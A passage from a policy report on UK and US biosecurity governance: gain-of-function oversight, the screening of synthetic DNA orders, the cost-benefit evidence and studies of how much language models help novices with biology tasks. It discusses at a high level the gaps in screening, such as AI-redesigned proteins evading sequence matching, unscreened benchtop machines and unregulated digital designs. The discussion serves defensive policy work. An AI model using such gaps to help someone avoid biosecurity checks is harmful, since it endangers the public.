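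The main weakness is that the process relies on applicants to recognise and declare the problem. UKRI encourages them to seek independent advice but does not require it, and it describes no routine audit of applicants who declare nothing. The policy also covers only research that UKRI funds, so it doesn't bind a company or wealthy individual who pays for the same experiment.

The Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel advises ministers on what the rules should be, but does not approve individual projects. DSIT set it up in 2023 with members from industry, universities and think tanks, and Lord (Patrick) Vallance became its chair. The panel meets quarterly and has helped DSIT choose its priorities, which include DNA screening, the security of biological data, and the combination of AI with engineering biology. The government published its voluntary screening guidance on the panel's recommendation.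 When DSIT is abolished, the panel will need another part of government to host it.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism's genes to give it new or stronger abilities. Much of it, such as making bacteria produce a medicine, is harmless. The controversial experiments are those that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more deadly or harder to treat.

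Supporters argue that scientists need to know which genetic changes make a pathogen dangerous so they can watch for them in the wild, and that drug developers need to know how resistance arises before patients die of it. Critics reply that a virus in nature may never acquire the changes that scientists found in a laboratory, that an accident could start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous result after publication. They also argue that safer experiments, such as those using viruses that cannot reproduce outside the laboratory, can answer many of the same questions.

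Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a range of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent for the annual probability of a pandemic caused by an accident in US research. If such a pandemic killed ten million people, the research would cause between 200 and 10,000 expected deaths a year. One useful vaccine could easily justify the work at the lower figure, but at the higher one supporters would have to show large benefits that no safer experiment could provide. These estimates can't tell us whether the field as a whole is justified, but they suggest that the few riskiest projects deserve an independent review.

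The UK does not ban any category of this research outright. Laboratories must follow safety and security laws, and public funders judge each proposal on its merits. This approach is flexible, but outsiders cannot easily find out how many risky projects funders have changed or refused.

### US policy since May 2025

The US has repeatedly changed its rules on risky research. The Obama administration paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, and a review framework followed in 2017, as the US magazine Reason (2025) recounted. A further policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed the deadline by more than ten months.

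The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a changed host range and the recreation of an extinct pathogen, and creating mirror organisms also counts.

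A project that only might achieve one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which should normally report within 90 days. That body can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that the rules do not apply. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose existing grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries that the US government designates as of concern.

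Earlier American rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones start from the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026, written for a federation of scientific societies). The change closes a gap but makes it much harder to tell which research is covered. Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to deter all research on infectious diseases (Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

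There is already some evidence of overreach. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Those projects stay on hold until agencies set up the review body and publish their detailed guidance, which is due within 180 days.

The UK could adopt the independent review and random audits without the ban. Both would address the weakness of relying on applicants' own declarations, and neither requires a perfect definition of dangerous research. They would cost money and delay some grants, so it would make sense to limit full reviews to a small number of high-risk proposals.

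The American policy has two large gaps of its own. Its ban covers only federally funded work, and officials acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. Institutions that receive federal grants must, however, report such work every year. The policy also does not cover "purely computational" research, even when scientists design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to build the design in a laboratory. Officials will set up a group to monitor AI and biology in the meantime.

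### What lists of organisms miss

Lists make the law more certain. A laboratory manager can look up whether a pathogen is on Schedule 5, an inspector can check the freezer for it, and a court can decide the case without arguing about what might have happened. The American dispute shows that much of this certainty is lost when officials regulate according to possible consequences instead.

But a list can only include what people already know about. In August 2026 the chair of the Convention's working group told delegates that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Whether a new design falls under an existing entry depends on how closely it resembles a listed organism and how the entry is worded. A note to Schedule 5 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* extends the entry for each toxin to any nucleic acid sequence that codes for it. This helps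 with a known toxin in an unfamiliar form, but not with a toxin that nobody has listed. The duties concern substances kept on premises, so they seem to cover DNA in a tube but not the same sequence in a computer file.

Suppose somebody in Britain uses their own money and an AI tool to design a dangerous new virus, then posts the sequence online without making it. UKRI would have no grant to withdraw, HSE no organism to inspect, and the police no listed substance to secure. A prosecutor might argue that design is part of "developing" a weapon under the 1974 Act, but would have no quantity of the virus to show a jury. The Terrorism Act 2000 criminalises collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but it allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which a scientist with a plausible research purpose might well have.

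The law should not necessarily forbid all such designs, because vaccine researchers need to study dangerous sequences too. Controls are easier to justify at the points where information becomes more dangerous. Safeguards on AI models apply while a design is being made, and checks on DNA orders apply when someone tries to turn it into a molecule. In July 2026 ministers promised to "scope options to legislate" on biological security, including the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biological capabilities, as soon as parliamentary time allowed, but they gave no date for a bill.

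## Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A digital design cannot make anyone ill until somebody turns it into physical DNA or RNA, often by ordering it from a synthesis company. The company sees the sequence and the customer's details, so it has a chance to stop a dangerous order that no regulator would otherwise hear about.

*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a plan from the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" on the way to a biological weapon, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it. According to the plan, scientists spent $300,000 making one viral genome in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

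Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, is more cautious. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that she pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and called screening only one tool among many. Screening is likely to help most against AI-designed organisms, because somebody has to synthesise a genome that has never existed in nature. It should help less against natural pathogens, which also exist in samples.

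### How a company checks an order

The company first finds out who is ordering, where they work and what they want the DNA for. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes and genomes. It looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA that help an organism cause disease or that encode a toxin.

Most orders pass and go straight to production. If the software finds a match, a specialist at the company examines it and may ask the customer to explain the project. A team developing a vaccine can usually explain its work easily, and can show that it has permission to work with the organism. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company should refuse the order and report it.

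Matching is difficult because living things share many genes. Part of a dangerous bacterium's genome may be identical to part of a harmless relative's, so software that flagged every resemblance would delay a lot of ordinary research. The UK guidance therefore recommends a "best match" approach, which flags a stretch of DNA only if its closest known match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin. This reduces false alarms, but the software can miss dangerous pathogens and toxins that the official lists omit.

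Companies also keep their own databases and differ in how they handle a match. An international group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, is trying to get them to agree on which sequences should cause concern. Agreement would also help customers, who would face the same questions from every supplier.

Screening software is fairly cheap, and some of it is free. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, notes that the skilled staff who review flagged orders cost more. The cost of screening therefore depends heavily on the number of false alarms.

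### Why most flagged orders are harmless

Suppose that companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people who intend harm. The software flags nine of those ten and 1 per cent of the legitimate orders. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Harmful orders | Legitimate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 990,000 |

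Only about one flagged order in 1,100 is harmful, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of all orders correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When harmful orders are very rare, false alarms outnumber real ones unless the test is almost perfect. If the software flagged only 0.1 per cent of legitimate orders, reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms to check, and one flagged order in 112 would be harmful.

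At €100 per review, the figure assumed in a European study, 10,000 false alarms a year would cost €1 million, or about €111,000 for each harmful order found. That is very little compared with the cost of an epidemic. But the companies pay for the reviews while nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so they have little financial reason to do the work well. A reviewer who has approved a thousand harmless orders in a row may also approve the next one without much thought.

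Better software can't remove all these false alarms, because in many cases the software has correctly identified a sequence from a dangerous organism and the customer is a scientist with a good reason to study it. Only the customer check can distinguish that scientist from an attacker. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for combining sequence checks with customer checks and other information about an order. This seems right, because the two checks cover each other's weaknesses.

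### What the UK guidance asks for

The science department (DSIT) published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The guidance covers everyone in the UK who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA or RNA, as well as companies that make benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory produce its own.

| Group | Main expectations |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | Verify customers, screen every sequence of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA), follow up matches, and refuse and report orders that remain suspicious |
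| Resellers | Verify customers and keep records |
| Makers of benchtop synthesisers | Sell capable machines only to verified users, build in screening, and track machines that change hands |
| Users | Give honest information about themselves and their work, and keep records of orders that contain sequences of concern |

A customer should give a name, an address and a statement of purpose. The supplier should ask for at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication history, a VAT number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. It should update this information at least every 18 months and keep records for three years. It should report suspicious orders to a dedicated address at the Metropolitan Police.

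The guidance builds on existing law. If an order contains a sequence covered by Schedule 5, the list of pathogens and toxins that sites must declare, the supplier should ask for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office. For some animal pathogens, it should ask for proof of a licence. The guidance is voluntary and creates no penalty for a supplier that doesn't ask.

Another weakness is that nobody tests whether a supplier's screening works. DSIT recommends the best-match approach but allows a supplier to use another method if the supplier judges it superior. This lets suppliers adopt better methods as the field moves quickly, but two companies could both say they follow the guidance while one misses far more than the other.

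### How many companies screen

DSIT commissioned a survey of whether suppliers and users were following the guidance. RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, ran it online until 30 January 2026 and promised that companies would face no consequences for admitting to little or no screening. The government said in July that the findings would inform updates to its approach, but it has not published the findings.

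When the results are published, they may overstate how common screening is, because taking part was voluntary and companies that screen are probably more willing to answer. Anonymity should make the answers more honest, but the survey records only what companies say they do, so it cannot show how often they catch dangerous orders.

International figures are not much better. The industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, requires its members to check both sequences and customers. It has long claimed that its members account for about 80 per cent of the global gene synthesis market, but the claim dates from 2009 and nobody has verified it. A newer map lists about 1,000 companies in 81 countries. It identifies 69 that screen orders and 16 that do not, but has little information about the rest.

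These figures are compatible because a few large companies dominate the market. Five members of the consortium alone earn nearly half of global gene synthesis revenue, so most synthetic DNA may come from companies that screen even if most companies do not. The share of companies that screen still matters for security, because an attacker would need only one company willing to supply a dangerous order.

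Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also sets a target for quality, which is that 90 per cent of suppliers recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Current data are too poor to show how far away either target is. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

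Suppliers told RAND Europe's researchers that they had contacts for reporting suspicious orders in the UK and the United States, but knew of none for the EU. They also did not know what the authorities did after receiving a report, so they could not learn which of their suspicions were justified.

### What AI-designed proteins do to screening

Most screening software recognises dangerous genes by their resemblance to known ones. AI design tools weaken this method because they can propose proteins that may do the same job as natural ones but have noticeably different sequences.

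In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through screening programs that DNA suppliers use. The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on updates that let the programs detect many of the versions they had missed, but not all. The study took place entirely on computers, so some of the missed designs might not have worked as real proteins.

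The finding is worrying, but it also shows that screening can adapt. Researchers found a weakness, told the developers before publishing, and helped to fix it. But a fix only helps if suppliers install it, and new design tools will probably make further fixes necessary. A law that named one approved method could soon be out of date, so it would be better to require suppliers to pass regular tests that include AI-designed sequences.

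NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. It is an early demonstration of a watermark for AI-generated proteins, a hidden mark in the sequence that does not impair the protein's function. A supplier could use the mark to recognise designs from tools with their own safeguards. A missing mark would reveal little, because natural sequences and designs from other tools would not have one. Watermarks could therefore speed up honest customers' orders, but suppliers would still need to check unmarked ones.

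### Whether compulsory screening is worth the cost

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that advised the government on its strategy, estimated in a December 2025 cost-benefit analysis that screening in the UK would yield about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. AEI expects a broadly similar result in the United States.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) adapted the think tank's model and compared three policies with current practice over ten years:

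| Policy | How it would work | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The EU publishes a code of conduct | €193 million |
| Conditional | Researchers with EU grants must buy from suppliers that screen | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory | Suppliers and professional users across the EU must follow the same rules | €4.6 billion |

The benefits are the expected savings from preventing accidents and attacks, which could cause deaths, illness and damage to farming. The costs include the checks themselves and any legitimate research that scientists delay, change, abandon or move abroad as a result. Mandatory screening does best in the model partly because closing the last gaps in screening helps more than closing the first ones. Closing the last gaps deters casual misuse and forces a determined attacker to make more attempts.

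RAND Europe estimated that the mandatory policy would bring €6 of benefits for every €1 of costs. With a net benefit of €4.6 billion, that implies costs of about €0.9 billion a year. This is surprisingly high, because the study puts the whole EU market for synthetic DNA and RNA at roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. €0.9 billion would pay for nine million reviews of flagged orders at €100 each, so most of the cost must be something else, presumably lost or delayed research. The result therefore depends more on how scientists would react to extra paperwork than on the price of screening software.

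The study's results were sensitive to how well screening works, how many people comply and the value of delayed research. The mandatory policy would be a net cost only if much more research were lost than expected, but the expected loss is itself based on interviews and simplified assumptions. If other countries also adopted screening, the net benefits would rise by about half.

The chance of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. If compulsory screening cost the UK £50 million a year, for example, it would break even on public finances alone if it reduced the annual chance of another £376 billion disaster like COVID-19 by 0.013 percentage points, or about one in 7,500. If ordered DNA created a 0.1 per cent chance of such a disaster each year, screening would have to prevent about 13 per cent of that risk to break even. If the chance were 0.01 per cent, even perfect screening would not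 break even.

This leaves out the value of the lives saved, which would make the case considerably stronger. But published estimates of catastrophic risk vary by much more than a factor of ten, so a ratio such as 3.5 or 6 is less precise than it looks. If RAND Europe's study overestimated the benefits sixfold, its mandatory policy would only break even. The two studies use the same model, so they do not independently confirm each other. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for better screening, partly funded the European one.

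Even so, compulsory screening seems worthwhile. Its likely burden is modest compared with the harm from even one serious event, and most large suppliers already do much of what it would require. Ministers could also reduce the uncertainty by measuring how often screening delays legitimate research, which is far easier than estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic.

### The UK's slow move towards a law

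After running a workshop for DSIT in October 2023, the think tank had proposed making screening compulsory in stages. Nelson and Rose recommended in *Report launch* that the government first publish guidance, then provide shared resources such as databases, then develop performance tests, and finally make screening a legal requirement. The government completed the first step with its 2024 guidance but left the next two largely to others, inviting universities, industry and think tanks to develop a database and better screening methods.

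In January 2026 the think tank presented its cost-benefit analysis to DSIT and the department's advisory panel. A parliamentarian asked what the government thought of it. Vallance (2026), in *Genetics*, replied that DSIT was monitoring the voluntary guidance and agreed that synthetic DNA was important to the economy. His answer did not address the estimated costs or benefits.

In August, a month after Starmer's ministers promised to decide by July 2027 whether to make screening compulsory, Bloomberg reported that Burnham's ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option, according to the story as carried by The Star (*UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*), was to amend existing laws to make companies confirm that their customers were legitimate and report warning signs. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships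 between AI companies and universities that hold large genetic datasets.

The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. A government spokesperson said only that ministers were considering what more they might need to do and that "we are not standing still". In October, the government announced a new organisation to apply AI to biological defence. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), did not mention a screening law. Ministers therefore seem interested in legislation but have not publicly committed to it.

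Amending the 2001 Act that contains Schedule 5 would probably be quicker than creating a separate system, because the guidance already asks suppliers to check whether customers have complied with the Act. But the Act regulates premises that hold listed substances, so it would have to be extended to regulate sales. It would also need to cover foreign suppliers that post DNA to British customers. Otherwise, British companies would be at a disadvantage and customers could still buy unscreened DNA from abroad.

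### American and European rules

American screening policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010. The Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump's order of May 2025 overturned that requirement and left its future uncertain, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

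A new US policy requires researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how certification will work. A supplier must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run mock attacks on the systems to find weaknesses. Violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and a ban on federal money for up to five years.

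This system is much stricter than the UK's, particularly because an outside body tests whether screening works. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary promises to verified compliance, but told *Science* that NIST would have to do a lot in a short time without guaranteed funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, and a future president could revise it.

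Congress could close the gap for private customers. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill. On 3 June GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) from researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to introduce the combined bill as a new one.

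The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. As an EU regulation, the Act would apply directly in every member state, so a supplier could not avoid screening by moving to one with weaker rules. When RAND Europe published its study in March 2026, negotiators had not settled the Act's exact scope, how authorities would enforce it or how it would fit with export controls.

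| Measure | Who would have to follow it | Legal force | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | Suppliers, resellers, machine makers and users in the UK | None of its own | In place since October 2024 |
| US federal policy | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Condition of funding | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
| US Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Gene synthesis suppliers, whoever their customers are | Federal law | Introduced, not passed |
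| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers across the EU | Law in every member state | Proposed December 2025, under negotiation in March 2026 |

Foreign rules could change what British suppliers do even if ministers delay a British law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that companies around the world may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. A British company that exports to America would then need to screen those orders, and would probably use the same system for all its others. Companies that sell only to privately funded customers in Britain would face much less pressure to screen, so a British law would affect them most.

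Ministers could also copy the American funding condition by attaching a similar one to UKRI grants, which should not require a new law. In RAND Europe's analysis, a conditional policy had about a quarter of the net benefit of a mandatory one. A grant condition would be useful in the interim, but it would not apply to an attacker with private money.

### Objections from industry

Suppliers worry most about cost and delay. A small company must spread the cost of software and trained reviewers over fewer orders, and a customer with an urgent project may go to a faster rival. AEI replies that free screening tools have reduced the burden and that a universal rule would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. This addresses unfair competition better than delay. Clear deadlines for reviewing orders and a way to recognise trusted customers would help reduce delay.

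Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole US market. This suggests they find the costs tolerable, but they may also benefit from rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. Hopkins lists this danger, known as regulatory capture, among the challenges for American policy. Governments can reduce it by accepting any screening system, including a free one, that passes an independent test.

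The next objection is that companies or research will move abroad. RAND Europe thinks large-scale relocation from Europe is unlikely because DNA is a small part of most research budgets and major suppliers already face similar expectations in several countries. The UK is a smaller market, so a supplier might be more willing to leave it if British rules were unusual. That is a good reason for the UK to copy American or European standards where possible. It has already held technical talks with the EU on screening.

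Benchtop synthesisers raise a different problem because no outside company sees what a laboratory makes on its own machine. The usual response is to build the check into the machine. The American policy requires new models to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines. The UK guidance partly addresses some of these older machines by recommending that manufacturers verify who buys refills if their machines need specially made chemicals.

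## What tests and trials show about language models

Screening catches people when they order synthetic DNA. The fear is that language models are increasing the number of people who could make use of a dangerous order. Researchers measure this effect, called uplift, usually by comparing people who have a language model with people who have only the internet.

A model's exam results don't measure uplift, because uplift also depends on the person using the model. A model might answer every virology question correctly and still be of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to ask.

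### Four kinds of evidence

The table lists the main kinds of study, from the least to the most like real laboratory work:

| Study | What researchers do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Put the same hard questions to models and experts | The model has the knowledge | Whether a person could use it |
| Written plans | Have graders score plans for an experiment | AI can produce or improve a plan | Whether anyone could carry it out |
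| Troubleshooting | Describe or show a failed experiment and ask what went wrong | The model can give a supervisor's advice | Whether a beginner would ask for it and follow it |
| Randomised laboratory trials | Let chance decide who works with AI, then count successes | AI makes people more successful at the bench | Whether this holds for other people, newer models and real attacks |

In a randomised trial, the group with AI and the group without it should start with similar skill and motivation. If the AI group then does much better, the AI is the most likely reason. Researchers can use only harmless tasks, so even a perfect trial would leave some doubt about how far its results apply to a real attack.

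Laboratory trials are rare mainly because they are slow and hard to repeat. The largest so far took four people more than a year. Researchers can rerun a question set on every new model, but a trial needs new participants and another long stretch in the laboratory. Money matters less. The largest trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. METR puts the cost of two well-known question sets at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

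### AISI's results in biology and chemistry

The main British evidence is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It covers two years of tests on more than 30 models, the latest from October 2025.

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry to test models' knowledge. It keeps them private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were up to 60 per cent ahead.

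That gap is relative, so a score 60 per cent above the biologists' 38 per cent is about 61 per cent, not 98. The gap cannot be in percentage points, because AISI also put the models of 2022 at 40 per cent below the biologists, and 40 points below 38 would be less than zero. Experts scored 44 per cent on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models did almost 90 per cent better, again in relative terms, so they scored about 83 per cent.

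With 280 questions, chance in which questions were chosen could move a score of 61 per cent by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the 23-point lead. The published scores for written plans cover only three tasks, as do those for advice based on photographs, where models overtook experts in mid-2025. Three tasks are too few to show that a model would do as well on others. AISI also uses language models to mark many of the answers, and is still working on how to check their marking.

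The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Experts answered questions in their own areas, and the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of them. Matching questions to expertise partly addresses the reasonable objection that a model's broad knowledge gives it an unfair advantage over specialists, who will do badly on questions outside their speciality.

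AISI also compared people. Non-experts wrote plans for an experiment, some with a model and some with only the internet, and those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, was 2.8 to 7.9. It is tempting to read this as "nearly five times likelier", but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. How much likelier success becomes depends on how common it was to begin with:

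| Feasible plans with the internet alone | Feasible plans if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The small number of participants adds further uncertainty. If 20 per cent succeeded with the internet alone, the interval for success with AI would run from 41 to 66 per cent. Even the low end would be a large effect, so the finding that models help beginners to plan looks solid.

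There is less evidence from laboratory work. AISI wrote that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures, and keen or able people may use a model more and also do better anyway. AISI also tested selected plans in a laboratory and found that they worked, but a beginner could still fail to carry them out.

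In October 2026 AISI's home page still linked to this first edition, so its main public biology figures were a year behind the latest models. Officials probably know more, because before that edition AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### How much models help with work at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. All the work was on a computer, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with only the internet got about 5 per cent of answers right, compared with over 17 per cent for those who could also use several leading models. The researchers report this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this is again a ratio of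 odds, and the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, average scores were 5.1 per cent for novices without AI, 22.2 per cent for experts without AI and 27.7 per cent for novices with AI. The scores are low partly because, in the format the researchers used, each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if every statement is correctly marked true or false. Somebody guessing would be right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

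Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The comparison between novices with and without AI is fairer and gives better evidence of uplift.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, where novices scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of using AI. If so, much of the help that models gave novices on the other sets came from finding and explaining the right source. That is still uplift, but a person who already has the source would gain less.

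Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to models averaged 25 per cent. The novices must have rejected correct answers, asked poor questions or not asked at all.

Studies of written plans have found larger benefits from AI since 2024. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American research institute, also found no significant benefit in a trial that year, though its participants used public models that often refused to answer. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that people with PhD-level training did almost twice as well with the model as with the internet alone. In a later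 Anthropic trial, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

These trials used different tasks and marking, so their results don't form a neat trend. Still, within two years the 2024 findings were no longer reassuring.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. Forecasters had tried to predict the trial's result, which slightly lowered their estimates of risk.

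The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everybody first had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks, which represented the skills needed for more dangerous work. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

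The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| The core task that most people completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
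| Estimate for a typical task, from all five combined | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the interval allows for a rate of about 2 to 17 per cent with AI. AI could have made novices much less successful or more than twice as successful.

The other rows suggest a modest benefit. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on the most-completed task was statistically significant. But it was one of several comparisons, and the researchers tested only for a benefit, not for harm, which makes significance easier to reach. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combines all the tasks and gives a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helps. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when low success rates had made the planned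 one uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a registered result.

The AI group also got further through the work. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. On the task that the most people completed, it finished about six days sooner. Partial progress would matter if people had longer than eight weeks, as a patient attacker might.

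Active Site, which ran the trial, summarises it fairly in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, saying the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The industry body Frontier Model Forum and the charitable funder Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial. Each had a representative on its advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested about ten employees who had no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reported some signs of a benefit, but the pilot had too few participants to show whether the benefit was real. The pilot is more useful as a demonstration of how to run such a study.

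### Why models help more on paper than in the laboratory

The obvious explanation is the one sceptics give, that beginners lack tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, as both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This is presumably because a video shows what to do with your hands. Experienced scientists seem to have a similar problem. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

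But lack of practical skill may protect us less than people assume. Over half of the internet-only group managed a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on inexperience is therefore a poor security strategy. The trial supports this for individual skills, but gives less support to the idea that beginners can easily combine them, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks.

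A second explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND studied the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on a task that begins with a choice made entirely at a computer. Sixty of the 77 people got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task.

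The practical part looks easier when only the 29 people who made the right choice are counted, because 12 successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, while 12 out of 56 is 21 per cent. If all 60 people had made the right choice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at laboratory work.

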